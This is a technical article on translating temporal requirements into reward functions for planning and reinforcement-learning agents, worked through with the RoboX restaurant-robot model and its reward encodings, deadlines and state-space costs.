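# Temporal Requirements as Reward Functions: Encodings for Reinforcement-Learning Agents and Their Pitfalls

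## Requirements, states and rewards

A restaurant robot has to be at table 1 within four time steps of a customer there asking to order. This is a requirement, a statement of what a system should bring about or keep true, written before any reward exists. Planning and learning agents choose actions to maximize their total reward, where each reward is a number they receive at a single time step. Somebody therefore has to translate the requirement into rewards, and the behaviour with the highest total reward should be the behaviour the requirement describes.

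The robot's description of its situation needs an extra entry, here a countdown that starts at the customer's request, so that the reward can depend on whether the robot arrives in time. Suppose that, without the countdown, the robot earns 100 points for moving to table 1 while the customer is waiting. The customer asked two steps ago on Monday and nine steps ago on Tuesday. On both days the robot moves from the dining room to table 1, and the table's status is "requested" before and after the move. Because the two steps have the same description, they earn the same reward, whatever number we choose, even though the robot met the requirement on Monday and broke it on Tuesday.

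Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997), in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, used almost this case, a goal achieved within *k* steps of a request, as an example of a natural specification that depends on history. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, also list keeping a property true, achieving a goal periodically, and achieving a goal once, after which it no longer matters. In one of their examples, a care robot has to make sure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Newer learning methods still face this difficulty. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, start from the observation that a reward for meeting a formal specification usually depends on the whole course of events and does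 not split into rewards for single steps.

### The robot's world

The robot, RoboX, and its restaurant, FoodX, come from *Optimal by Design* (Elrakaiby, Spoletini and Nuseibeh, 2020), which presents a framework for autonomous systems that must keep adapting to changes around them. An engineer describes the system in a small modelling language, and the software computes in advance the best action for every situation the description allows.

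The alternative is to call a planner whenever something changes. If a weak-battery signal arrives while RoboX is on its way to a customer, such a controller either stops until it has a new plan or continues with one that may no longer be the best. A precomputed controller only looks up its next action in a table, which took about 200 nanoseconds in tests by Elrakaiby and colleagues. In their simulations of 100,000 steps, the precomputed controllers also satisfied more goals per step than the planner-based ones. However, events in the simulated restaurant followed the model's own probabilities, so the comparison does not show how the controllers perform when the model is wrong.

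A description in the language has four main parts. Variables record the situation. RoboX's location has seven possible values, and each of the four tables has one of nine statuses, from "empty" through "requested" and "ready" to "paid". Actions are what the robot can do, and they may have a cost and an uncertain effect. For example, moving from the dining room to the kitchen costs 10, succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. Exogenous events are changes the robot does not control, such as customers arriving, ordering or paying. Their probabilities can depend on the situation. At each step, seated customers ask to order with probability 0.9 if they have looked at the menu and 0.2 if they have not.

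The last ingredient is the requirements, each with a reward that reflects its importance. The requirement about table 1 looks like this:

```
achieve location=atTable1 within 4
if table1=requested reward 100
```

The condition after "if" activates the requirement, and an optional "unless" clause releases the robot from it. The language has fourteen requirement types, which differ in whether a condition must become true or stay true, and in whether there is a deadline.

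### States, policies and returns

The framework compiles such a description into a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. An MDP consists of

- a set of states *S* and a set of actions *A*;
- a probability Pr*ₐ*(*s*, *s′*) of moving from state *s* to state *s′* under action *a*;
- a transition reward R*ₐ*(*s*, *s′*), the number paid on that move;
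- a discount factor γ, usually a little below one.

A state assigns a value to every variable. Three sets of variables alone, the locations, the table statuses and a yes-or-no menu flag for each table, give 734,832 combinations. But Elrakaiby and colleagues say their prototype can handle thousands of states, and examples worked by hand have to be much smaller.

Two states are enough to show the parts at work. Let D stand for "in the dining room" and K for "in the kitchen", and suppose that reaching the kitchen meets a requirement worth 100. In *Optimal by Design* the transition reward is the sum of the rewards for requirements met on the move, minus the cost of the action. An attempt to reach the kitchen from D therefore has two possible outcomes:

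- the robot arrives in K, with probability 0.8 and reward 100 − 10 = 90;
- the robot stays in D, with probability 0.2 and reward 0 − 10 = −10.

A run is one sequence of states and actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power *t*:

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. (Elrakaiby and colleagues call it a strategy.) Since moves and events are random, one policy can produce many different runs, and its value is the expected return over all of them. Take the policy "keep trying for the kitchen", and assume there is nothing more to earn after arrival. Its value V at D satisfies

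V = 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10 + γV),

which gives V = 70 / (1 − 0.2γ), or about 87.1 when γ is 0.98. Standing still earns nothing and costs nothing, so its value is 0. Trying for the kitchen is the optimal policy here, meaning that no other policy has a higher value.

Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and determines how much distant rewards count. At γ = 0.98, a reward of 100 is worth about 36 if it arrives after 50 steps, 13 after 100 and 5 after 150. Within that range, the optimal policy can act ahead of need. For example, RoboX may wait in the dining room rather than the kitchen before anyone has ordered, because an order is likely to come.

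All of this rests on the assumption that the probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. This is the Markov assumption, and a reward that satisfies it is called Markovian. The assumption rules out simply rewarding the agent for reaching table 1 in time, but under it every finite MDP with discounting has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and standard algorithms find it. Researchers therefore usually keep the assumption and add the missing memory to the state. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019), this is possible in all but pathological cases. In *Optimal by Design*, the memory consists of requirement variables, which are extra state variables that record whether a requirement is inactive, in force or counting down.

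### Planning and learning

The calculation for the kitchen used the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. An agent that has such probabilities can work out the best policy without taking a step, which is called planning. Value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, repeatedly applies equations like the one for V to every state until the values settle.

In reinforcement learning, the agent is not given the transition probabilities. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe the usual setting in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. The agent knows the states and actions, and it can use a simulator or the physical robot to return the system to a starting state, or to carry out an action and see which state follows. An agent that keeps trying to reach the kitchen will get there about four times in five, and from those attempts it can estimate the transition probability or learn the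 value of the action directly. *Optimal by Design* is a planning framework. Elrakaiby and colleagues mention learning as one way to obtain probabilities that an engineer cannot supply, but leave it for future work.

The difference matters when a reward depends on history. A planner's designer notices the problem while writing the model, because R*ₐ*(*s*, *s′*) cannot refer to what happened two steps ago. A learning algorithm will run on whatever rewards it receives, even if they depend on history. Gaon and Brafman describe a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet had it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the robot may learn never to make coffee or to make it all the time, depending on how often people ask and how large the penalty is for making a cup. Adding a state variable that records whether an order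 is still open fixes this.

### Temporal operators and goal patterns

Before anyone can encode a requirement, they have to pin down what it means. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences of states, and four of its operators do most of the work:

- *next*: when RoboX takes the order at table 1, the table's status is "received" at the next step;
- *eventually*: table 1 eventually pays;
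- *always*: the battery is always charged;
- *until*: RoboX stays out of the office until table 1 has paid.

"Until" is stricter than it sounds because it requires table 1 to pay at some point. Requirements engineers often prefer the weaker "unless", which RoboX also satisfies by staying out of the office forever if the customers never pay. They also put time limits on "eventually", such as "within four steps".

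The requirement types in *Optimal by Design* extend goal patterns from KAOS, a method for eliciting and analysing requirements. KAOS stands for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied" (van Lamsweerde, 2003, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*). A KAOS goal defines a set of admissible histories of the system and its surroundings. In *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals*, Letier and van Lamsweerde (2002) write the four basic patterns with a current condition C, a target condition T and a new condition N. In these patterns, "whenever" applies at every moment of the history.

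| Pattern | Form | Restaurant example |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve | whenever C, eventually T | Whenever table 1 asks to order, RoboX eventually comes to it |
| Cease | whenever C, eventually not T | Whenever the dining room is empty, RoboX eventually leaves it |
| Maintain | whenever C, T holds (or holds unless N) | Whenever RoboX is carrying a dish, its tray is level |
| Avoid | whenever C, T does not hold (or does not hold unless N) | Whenever RoboX is carrying a dish, it is not in the office |

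In van Lamsweerde's terms, achieve and cease goals generate behaviour, while maintain and avoid goals restrict it. A robot that never moves can satisfy any number of avoid goals, but it fails the achieve goal as soon as a customer at table 1 asks to order.

The requirement for table 1 is an achieve goal with a deadline: whenever there is a request from table 1, RoboX must be there within four steps. This formula refers to states after the request, but the reward is given on arrival, when the request is already in the past. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus and colleagues proposed attaching rewards to formulas in a temporal logic whose operators refer to the past, such as "previously", "once" and "since". With these operators, an engineer can reward any state in which the goal holds and a request occurred within the last *k* steps. Reward machines, a later method, provide the same memory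 through small finite-state machines that take events as input and output rewards based on their current state.

### What a run satisfies and what a reward ranks

Even with the right memory, a requirement and a reward are different kinds of things. Jothimurugan and colleagues write a requirement as a function that gives a run 1 if it meets the requirement and 0 if it does not. The average of this function over a policy's runs is the policy's probability of meeting the requirement. A reward function gives each policy an expected discounted sum, which can be any number.

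A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that rewards get their meaning only from how they rank policies. Two reward functions that produce the same ranking express the same goal, however different their numbers. Reading through the numbers is therefore a poor way to check an encoding. It is more useful to check whether the encoding is faithful, meaning that every policy that is optimal under the reward has the highest possible probability of meeting the requirement.

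Ranking policies by expected reward can give a different order from ranking them by how often they meet the requirement. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that table 1 makes one request, worth 100 points if RoboX arrives in time. One policy keeps the robot circling near the tables. It succeeds in 90% of runs and loses 20 points to movement, for an expected total of 70. A second policy moves the robot less. It succeeds in only 80% of runs but loses 5 points, for a total of 75, so it ranks higher by reward. Elrakaiby and colleagues include action costs so that engineers can trade requirements against effort. The ranking is therefore a fault only if the restaurant owner wanted the robot to reach the table in time as often as possible, however much it had to move.

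Changing the reward values cannot always make a reward function match a requirement. Abel and Ho recount a 2021 theorem by Abel and others showing that, for some divisions of policies into acceptable and unacceptable, no Markovian reward gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one.

Many failures have more ordinary causes, and three kinds of mistake are common enough to need names.

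A reward function can unintentionally reward a state, or a cycle of states, that the requirement was never about. In an example from Abel and Ho, a runner is rewarded for beating yesterday's time but not penalized for running slower, so the runner earns the most reward by alternating forever between slowing down and improving.

A penalty meant to discourage wasted movement can grow so large that the optimal policy is to leave table 1 waiting.

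*Environment events the model omits.* A policy that is optimal in the model can still fail in the restaurant if something happens there that the model has no event for. According to *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a machine-learning system's specification secures a requirement only under certain assumptions about the surroundings, and if those are incomplete, the requirement can fail even though the specification looks correct. Some of these assumptions are about people. KAOS calls a goal assigned to someone outside the software an expectation, because the software cannot enforce it. The goal that table 1 eventually pays is partly an expectation about the customers, and RoboX's model covers it with a probability that an engineer had to supply.

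## Achieve and maintain requirements as rewards on single transitions

An unconditional requirement has no activation condition, cancellation condition or deadline, so it applies at every moment. In the language of Elrakaiby and colleagues, `achieve table1=paid` requires RoboX to get table 1 to pay repeatedly, and `maintain location=inDining_room` requires it to stay in the dining room. Only the unconditional types work without a requirement variable, because the states before and after a transition determine their reward.

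Let S be the required condition and *r* the reward. On a transition from state *s* to state *s′*,

- achieve S pays *r* if S is false in *s* and true in *s′*, and otherwise 0;
- maintain S pays *r* if S is true in both *s* and *s′*, and otherwise 0.

An engineer could also encode these requirements by rewarding every state where S holds, giving a reward only the first time S becomes true, or penalizing every state where S fails. Rewarding only the first time requires one extra bit of memory to record whether S has been true before.

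### One run, five scores

Suppose S is false, true, true, false, true, true, true and false in eight successive states. With *r* = 1 and no discounting, the seven transitions score as follows.

| S before → after | Achieve | Maintain | Every state with S | First time only | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 → 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
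| 0 → 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 → 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 → 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Total** | **2** | **3** | **5** | **1** | **−2** |

On this run, "eventually S" is true and "always S" is false. The rewards in the last three columns depend only on the state after each transition, so the first state contributes nothing to any of them.

Whenever S holds after a transition, it has either just become true or stayed true, so the achieve and maintain scores add up to the score from rewarding every state where S holds (2 + 3 = 5). The penalty score is this total minus one point for each of the seven transitions (5 − 7 = −2).

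### What each reward maximises

The achieve reward counts the number of times S becomes true. A run in which S becomes true immediately and stays true scores 1, which is less than the run in the table, and an agent may undo an achievement to repeat it. Counting is appropriate for `achieve table1=paid`, where each new payment is worth having.

Even there, a high reward count does not guarantee a high probability that table 1 keeps giving rewards forever. Suppose one policy gets a reward every 10 steps but has a 10% chance of breaking the robot at the start, while a slower policy gets a reward every 100 steps without fail. The first averages 0.09 rewards per step and the second 0.01, so the achieve reward favours the first, although only the second is certain to keep receiving rewards. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021)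 proves that, under long-run average reward, no reward machine written without reference to a particular MDP can avoid this problem in every MDP. For any such machine, there is some MDP in which the policy with the best average reward does not have the highest probability of making S true infinitely often.

The maintain reward equals the time in S minus one point for each separate visit, because a visit of *n* states contains only *n* − 1 transitions from S to S. An interruption of *k* states therefore reduces the total by *k* + 1 points. If two policies spend the same amount of time in the dining room, the one with fewer, longer visits earns more maintain reward, whereas a reward for every state with S gives both the same total.

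A penalty for each state where S fails ranks policies in the same order as a reward for each state where S holds, as long as all runs have the same length. If a run can end early, the two can rank policies differently. For example, if a flat battery ends the run while RoboX is stuck in the office, the robot avoids further penalties under the first encoding but loses all future rewards under the second.

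With discounting, rewarding only the first occurrence of S encourages the agent to reach S early, even if that makes it less likely to reach S at all. At γ = 0.98, a policy that is certain to reach S on transition 61 has a value of about 0.30. A policy that reaches S on transition 11 half the time, and otherwise never, ranks higher, with a value of about 0.41. Without discounting, the value is the probability that S ever becomes true, so the reward correctly encodes "eventually S". Thiébaux and colleagues also list a reward for every state from the first achievement onwards. In an endless run with discounting, this multiplies every policy's value by 1/(1 − γ), so the ranking doesn't change.

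### A high share of time is not "always"

Elrakaiby and colleagues describe an unconditional maintain requirement as a condition that the system must always maintain, but their reward can be higher for a policy that never does this than for one that usually does. Suppose RoboX starts in the dining room and must stay there for a run of 101 states. Under policy A, it stays for the whole run 80% of the time, and otherwise leaves on the first transition and never returns. Under policy B, it steps out for a single state in the middle of every run. Ignoring discounting, the expected total reward is 80*r* for A and 98*r* for B. Raising *r* multiplies both totals by the same number, so B still ranks higher.

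*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) compares these two standards as constraints on a policy that maximises some other reward. The paper points out that a limit on average violations can allow a violation in every run, which is unacceptable if the violation is a car hitting a pedestrian.

A very strict limit on the average guarantees "always" with high probability. If a run has *n* states, any run with a violation spends at least 1/*n* of its time in violation. So if the expected share of time in violation is at most δ/*n*, the probability of any violation is at most δ. For 101 states and δ = 0.05, the robot would have to be in the dining room about 99.95% of the time on average.

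The guarantee does not hold in reverse. For example, a policy that stays inside for the whole of 96% of runs, and is outside for half of each remaining run, meets a 95% standard for "always" but fails the limit on the average because it spends only 98% of its time inside. An engineer who uses the average therefore excludes some acceptable policies, unless δ is zero, in which case the two standards are equivalent.

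Discounting also weakens the guarantee, because late violations count for less. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for how much the guarantee weakens. With 101 states and γ = 0.98, a limit designed to guarantee "always" with probability 95% guarantees it with a probability of only about 84%.

### Best-effort and strict maintenance

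For maintain requirements that last a fixed time, the language of Elrakaiby and colleagues distinguishes best-effort from strict compliance. Best-effort compliance does not require the condition to hold at every moment of the period.

A best-effort requirement might be to maintain S for 5 steps, with a reward of 20. Once the requirement is active, a countdown starts as soon as S holds, and it continues even if S lapses. The agent receives 20 for each transition within the countdown if S is true both before and after it. The five countdown states have four transitions between them, so the agent receives 80 in total if S holds throughout. If S fails only in the third state, the transitions into and out of that state give no reward, and the agent receives 40 for the other two.

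The strict types use the keyword `reward_once` instead of `reward`, which suggests a single reward for the whole period. On that reading, a strict version with a reward of 80 gives 80 if S holds throughout the period and nothing otherwise.

Whether a requirement calls for strict or best-effort compliance depends on what a lapse does. A robot that is in the dining room for 95% of the evening is nearly as useful as one that never leaves, so best-effort compliance is enough. Carrying soup requires strict compliance, because a tray that is level for only 95% of the way to the table has probably spilled it. The unconditional maintain reward is a best-effort reward, despite its name.

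### Conditions that start true, last an instant or have to lapse

*S is already true at the start.* If RoboX begins the evening in the dining room, "eventually in the dining room" is already true. The achieve reward is zero for staying there, so the robot has to leave and come back to get any reward. A first-occurrence reward avoids this if its memory bit starts at "already happened". Every policy then gets the same reward, which is correct because the requirement is already met.

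If the robot instead starts in the kitchen, it has already violated "always in the dining room", so every policy satisfies that requirement with probability zero. The maintain reward still gives the robot an incentive to go to the dining room and stay there, which is probably what the owner meant.

The maintain reward is never given for a condition S that is true for only an instant, because S is never true in two states in a row. The achieve reward normally rewards such a condition, but it can miss an instant that falls within a single time step. In the restaurant model, the robot's action takes effect first, and then events can change the state again before the step ends. If RoboX delivers a meal and the customer pays in the same step, table 1 goes straight from "collected" to "paid". No recorded state has the status "delivered", so `achieve table1=delivered` gives no reward for a successful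 delivery. An engineer can avoid this by rewarding "delivered or paid", or by adding a variable that the delivery sets and the payment does not change.

*S has to lapse for a while.* A robot that must always stay in the dining room can never fetch food. It cannot go to a table either, because the location variable holds only one value at a time, and "at table 1" and "in the dining room" are different values. If the engineer counts the tables as part of the dining room, the robot can visit them, but a trip to the kitchen still takes three transitions (going there, collecting the dish and coming back), none of which earns the maintain reward.

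Suppose each of the two moves incurs a penalty of 10 and always succeeds, and the delivery earns a reward of 100. Ignoring discounting and any other penalties, the trip gains 80 points but forfeits three maintain rewards. The robot is 65 points better off for going if each maintain reward is 5 points, but 10 points worse off if each is 30, in which case it doesn't deliver the food. The best-effort reward therefore makes delivery depend on the weights, while a strict version would forbid the trip whatever the weights. Neither expresses what the owner wants, which is for the robot to stay in the dining room except when there is food to fetch. The requirement itself has to include that condition.

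### Making the first failure final

One way to recover strict maintenance is to make failure absorbing, so that once S fails, the model moves to a state the agent can never leave. Suppose the agent earns 1 point per step until the first failure and nothing afterwards. Alur and colleagues showed that this reward is faithful to "always S" if the agent maximises its long-run average reward. A run averages 1 if it never fails and 0 if it fails at any point, so the expected average is the probability of "always S".

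With discounting, the same rewards favour late failure. At γ = 0.98, a policy that in every run collects 60 rewards and then fails has a value of about 35, while one that never fails in half of its runs and fails immediately in the other half has a value of 25. Alur and colleagues proved more generally that no discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, is faithful to "always S" under every possible set of transition probabilities.

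A large penalty can still work for a particular system. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies deterministic systems with an absorbing set of failure states. In some states the system has not failed yet but can no longer avoid failing, as when RoboX has some charge left but is too far from its charger. If there is an upper limit on how long the system can take to fail from such states, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy avoid failure wherever that is possible. Any larger penalty does the same, and the policy is also the best one for the original task among those that never fail. This is compatible with the theorem of Alur and colleagues, because the size of the penalty depends on how the system behaves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) has a similar result for an agent that stays in the failure state and loses a fixed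 amount at every step.

When actions have random effects, the best a policy can do may be to make failure unlikely. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) found a penalty that does this for undiscounted tasks that end in either a goal or a failure. The penalty depends on how long the task can take and how much control the agent has over the outcome.

*Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a stronger theorem, under which any penalty below the ordinary reward is enough if a safe policy exists. That cannot be true when ordinary rewards differ widely. At γ = 0.9, suppose safe behaviour gives a reward of 0 at every step, while a risky action gives 10 and then leads to a failure state that gives −1 at every step forever. The risky action has a discounted return of 10 − 9 = 1, so the optimal policy takes it.

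A penalty is also a poor way to express a small tolerance for failure. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, the optimal policy always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At 10, all policies are equally good, whatever their probability of failing, so no penalty makes the policy with the permitted risk the only optimal one.

Large penalties can also make learning harder. When Mestres and colleagues trained a small drone, raising the penalties made training unstable. In their experiments with humanoid robots, a well-chosen penalty worked about as well as their own constrained method, but the right penalty size varied greatly between tasks.

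### After the first failure

An absorbing state does not accurately describe the situation of a robot that leaves the dining room once at seven o'clock, because the evening continues. If the reward is zero from then on, every policy has the same value, so the robot has no reason to go back. If moving is penalized, its best policy is to stand still in the kitchen. Adding a fixed penalty at every later step does not change this, because the robot receives it wherever it goes.

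Suppose instead that the robot receives one large penalty for its first failure and then continues to collect ordinary rewards. It has a reason to keep working, but no reason to avoid a second failure. Massiani and colleagues note that the penalty must also be larger, to outweigh whatever the agent can collect after failing. Penalizing every state in violation gives the robot a reason to return, but if the penalty is small, the robot will again leave the dining room whenever leaving gains it more reward than the penalty takes away. An engineer can combine the two by giving a large penalty for the first failure and a modest maintain reward throughout. The robot then has a strong reason to avoid the first failure and a weaker reason to return after it.

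None of this helps if failure is certain in the long run. Suppose that one policy has a 0.1% chance of letting the battery run down at each step and another has a 0.05% chance. Over an unlimited time, both will fail with probability 1, so both satisfy "always charged" with probability 0. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to make policies worse in such cases and suggest limiting the risk instead. A time limit also makes the policies distinguishable. Over 1,000 steps, the first keeps the battery charged throughout in about 37% of runs and the second in about 61%. If the period starts at a fixed time and there are no other rewards or penalties, a single reward at the end for keeping the battery charged throughout ranks the two correctly, even with discounting.

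## Conditions, cancellations and deadlines

A robot that should stay in the dining room except when there is food to fetch needs a requirement that switches on and off. In the language of Elrakaiby and colleagues, the activation condition A follows "if" and the cancellation condition Z follows "unless". Suppose that a customer at table 1 can wave for service, and that the variable `calls1` is true only in the step when this happens. RoboX should then come to the table, unless the customer pays first:

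```
achieve location=atTable1 if calls1
unless table1=paid reward 100
```

As with the deadline for table 1, the reward depends on what happened earlier. If RoboX moves to the table when nobody is waving, an earlier call may still be open, or RoboX may already have answered it. Only the first case should earn 100 points, so the state has to record whether a call is open.

Some conditions need no extra variable because the state already records them. *Optimal by Design* gives the example `achieve table1=received if table1=requested`. The table's status stays at "requested" until RoboX takes the order, so a reward for the change from "requested" to "received" would be enough. The framework still adds a variable, which doubles the nominal number of states, although the table's status always determines the variable's value.

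### The requirement variable

For a conditional achieve requirement, the variable has two values, inactive and in force. It follows these rules:

- if it is inactive and A is true, it changes to in force;
- if it is in force and either S or Z is true, it changes to inactive;
- a transition earns the reward if the requirement is in force and S is false before it, and S is true after it.

The following run shows them at work. Each row describes the state at the end of a step.

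| Step | What happens | Variable | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | RoboX is in the kitchen | inactive | |
| 1 | The customer waves | in force | 0 |
| 2 | RoboX reaches the dining room | in force | 0 |
| 3 | RoboX reaches table 1 | inactive | 100 |
| 4 | The customer waves again, with RoboX still there | in force | 0 |
| 5 | RoboX stays at table 1 | inactive | 0 |
| 6 | RoboX returns to the dining room | inactive | 0 |
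| 7 | The customer waves | in force | 0 |
| 8 | The customer pays | inactive | 0 |
| 9 | RoboX reaches table 1 | inactive | 0 |

Steps 7 to 9 show a cancellation working as intended. Steps 4 and 5 are less satisfactory, because RoboX is already at the table when the customer calls and earns nothing. The third rule requires S to be false first. RoboX would earn 100 points by walking away at step 5, which leaves the requirement in force, and coming back at step 6. If each move carries a 10-point penalty, the detour gains 80 points.

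A conditional maintain requirement uses the same two values, but it gives the robot a reward whenever it complies while the requirement is in force. An engineer could tell RoboX to stay in the dining room if table 1's food is in preparation, unless the food is ready. The robot would then receive a reward for each step it waits and lose nothing by going to the kitchen once the food is ready.

### The order of updates within a step

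The formal appendix to *Optimal by Design* specifies the order of updates within a step. RoboX's action takes effect first, and then every requirement variable updates, using its own old value and the new values of the other variables. Next, the events that occur change the state one at a time, and the requirement variables update again after each event. The reward depends only on the states at the start and end of the whole step.

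Because updates use the new values, the requirement is in force in the same state where the call appears, and RoboX can earn the reward on the next step. If the customer pays in the same step that RoboX arrives, RoboX still earns its 100 points, because the reward rule does not mention Z.

A condition that holds only partway through a step can end a requirement without earning a reward. If the customer pays in the same step that RoboX delivers the meal, the delivery again earns no reward. The variable also becomes inactive as soon as the meal arrives, so the requirement is no longer in force.

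The order of events can also matter, although the framework assumes it does not. Suppose RoboX is at table 1 when the customer there waves, and new customers sit down at table 3 in the same step. If the wave comes first, the requirement comes into force, but the update after the second event makes it inactive again because RoboX is already at table 1. If the wave comes second, the requirement is still in force when the step ends. Only in that case does RoboX earn 100 points by walking away and returning.

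Elrakaiby and colleagues explain that events happen at the same time as the action, so they do not advance a countdown. However, in the appendix's rules for a maintain requirement with a fixed duration, the rule for events still contains a line that ends the requirement when its countdown is 1. If this line is taken literally, a customer sitting down at table 3 could shorten the period by a step. The line is probably a mistake, but someone could easily copy it into a program.

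### Rewards for formulas about the past

Elrakaiby and colleagues took the idea of the requirement variable from *Rewarding Behaviors*, by Bacchus and colleagues. That paper gives an algorithm that takes any set of rewarded formulas about the past and builds an ordinary MDP whose states store enough history to evaluate them. In *Representing Rewards with PLTL*, Thiébaux (2006) collects the most useful formulas. Below, *f* is the condition to achieve and *c* is a command, such as a customer's wave.

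| Behaviour that earns the reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| The first occurrence of *f* only | *f*, and not previously once *f* |
| *f* at most once every *k* steps | *f*, and *f* was false at each of the last *k* steps |
| Every *f* after the first command | *f*, and once *c* |
| The first *f* after each command | *f*, and previously (not *f* since *c*) |
| *f* within *k* steps of a command | *f*, and *c* was true at one of the last *k* steps |

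The fourth formula describes nearly the same behaviour as the conditional achieve requirement, and it also needs one bit of memory. Let *m* stand for "previously (not *f* since *c*)". A standard equivalence for "since" turns this into an update rule that looks back only one step:

*m* at the next step = *c*, or (*m* and not *f*).

A command sets the bit, and achieving *f* clears it unless a new command arrives at the same moment. The state earns the reward if *f* and *m* are both true.

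The two encodings differ when RoboX is already at the table. At step 4 of the run above, the wave sets *m* for step 5. RoboX is still at table 1 at step 5, so it earns 100 points by staying and has no reason to walk away and come back. An engineer can add a cancellation by also clearing *m* when Z is true.

With one step per hour, the second formula needs *k* = 7 for an eight-hour schedule. If *k* = 8 and a patient takes pills at hours 10, 18 and 26, only the pill at hour 10 earns a reward, because the other two each have a pill exactly eight steps before them. The last formula rewards every state with *f* in the period. With *k* = 4, a robot that reaches the table one step after the wave and stays there earns the reward four times, while one that arrives on the fourth step earns it once. Adding the condition from the fourth formula limits the robot to one reward per command.

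Some conditions on the past require many extra states. To know at every step whether *f* was true exactly *k* steps ago, the state must store the truth of *f* at each of the last *k* steps. That takes *k* bits, which multiplies the number of states by up to 2 to the power *k*. Thiébaux and colleagues use the formula for this condition to show that even the smallest equivalent MDP can be exponentially large in the formula's length.

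### Deadlines as countdowns

In *Optimal by Design*, a deadline can be flexible, written `within`, as in the four-step requirement for table 1. It can also be exact, written `after`:

```
achieve location=inKitchen after 4
if table1=ready reward 100
```

Here RoboX has to be in the kitchen exactly four steps after the notification that the food is ready. Both types of deadline use the same countdown variable, which starts at 4 on activation and falls by one at each step. If RoboX is in the required place for only one step, it earns the following.

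| Steps after activation | Countdown before the step | `within 4` | `after 4` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | inactive | 0 | 0 |

The last row depends on when the countdown can restart. The status in Table 1 stays "requested" until RoboX takes the order, and an inactive requirement becomes active whenever its activation condition is true. If that rule also applies to deadlines, the countdown runs out on step 4 and restarts at 4 on step 5. A robot that arrives on step 9 is then within the second countdown and earns the full 100 points despite being five steps late. An engineer can prevent this by starting the countdown only when the status changes to "requested", and the rest of this discussion assumes this approach.

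A second trigger can also arrive during the countdown for the first. This is harmless for `within`, because one visit satisfies every open request and the oldest request has the earliest deadline. With `after`, two notifications two steps apart are due at different times, and a single countdown cannot track both. A full record has to show which of the last four steps contained a notification, which takes 16 values instead of five.

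In *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Kabanza and Slaney (2002) describe a method that produces such countdowns automatically. They write rewards as formulas about the future, for example "whenever there is a command, if *q* is true exactly four steps later, give a reward then". The planner keeps the formula as part of the state and rewrites it at each step. After a command, the formula contains a condition on *q* with four "next" operators in front, and each step removes one. If a second command arrives, the formula gains a second condition with its own number of operators and keeps the first.

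### The price in states

A four-step deadline gives the requirement variable five values: inactive, 4, 3, 2 and 1. With one such requirement for each of the four tables, there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Multiplying these by the restaurant's 734,832 combinations of other variables gives 459,270,000 in total.

The length of a time step matters as much as the number of tables. A countdown for a four-minute deadline needs five values with one-minute steps and 241 with one-second steps. With one-second steps, four tables' countdowns alone have about 3.4 billion combinations.

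However, most of these states can never occur. The countdown for a table runs only while its status is "requested", because RoboX has to be at the table to take the order, and being there ends the countdown. A table therefore has at most 13 combinations of status and countdown (five for "requested" and one for each of the other eight statuses) instead of 9 × 5 = 45. The restaurant then has at most about 3.2 million states, which is 4.4 times the original number instead of 625 times. A planner benefits from this only if it starts from the initial state and adds states as it reaches them, instead of listing every combination in advance.

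Some countdowns are also irrelevant to the best policy. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. In bad weather, any delivery attempt may be too risky, so the robot should stay inside no matter how long ago the order came. Their 1997 method represents policies as decision trees and can leave the time since the order out of the bad-weather branch.

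### Late, early and out of reach

Suppose RoboX is five moves from table 1 when the customer asks to order, so it cannot meet the four-step deadline. If each move earns a reward of −10, going to the table earns −50 and staying put earns 0. The optimal policy is therefore to stay put unless another reward makes the trip worthwhile, even though the customer would probably prefer a late robot to none.

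A penalty for missing the deadline does not help here, because RoboX incurs it whether it moves or not. Without discounting, giving 100 points for each deadline met and −50 for each one missed produces the same total as giving 150 for each one met and deducting 50 for every request. If RoboX cannot influence the number of requests, this deduction is the same for every policy, so the penalty has the same effect on behaviour as raising the reward from 100 to 150.

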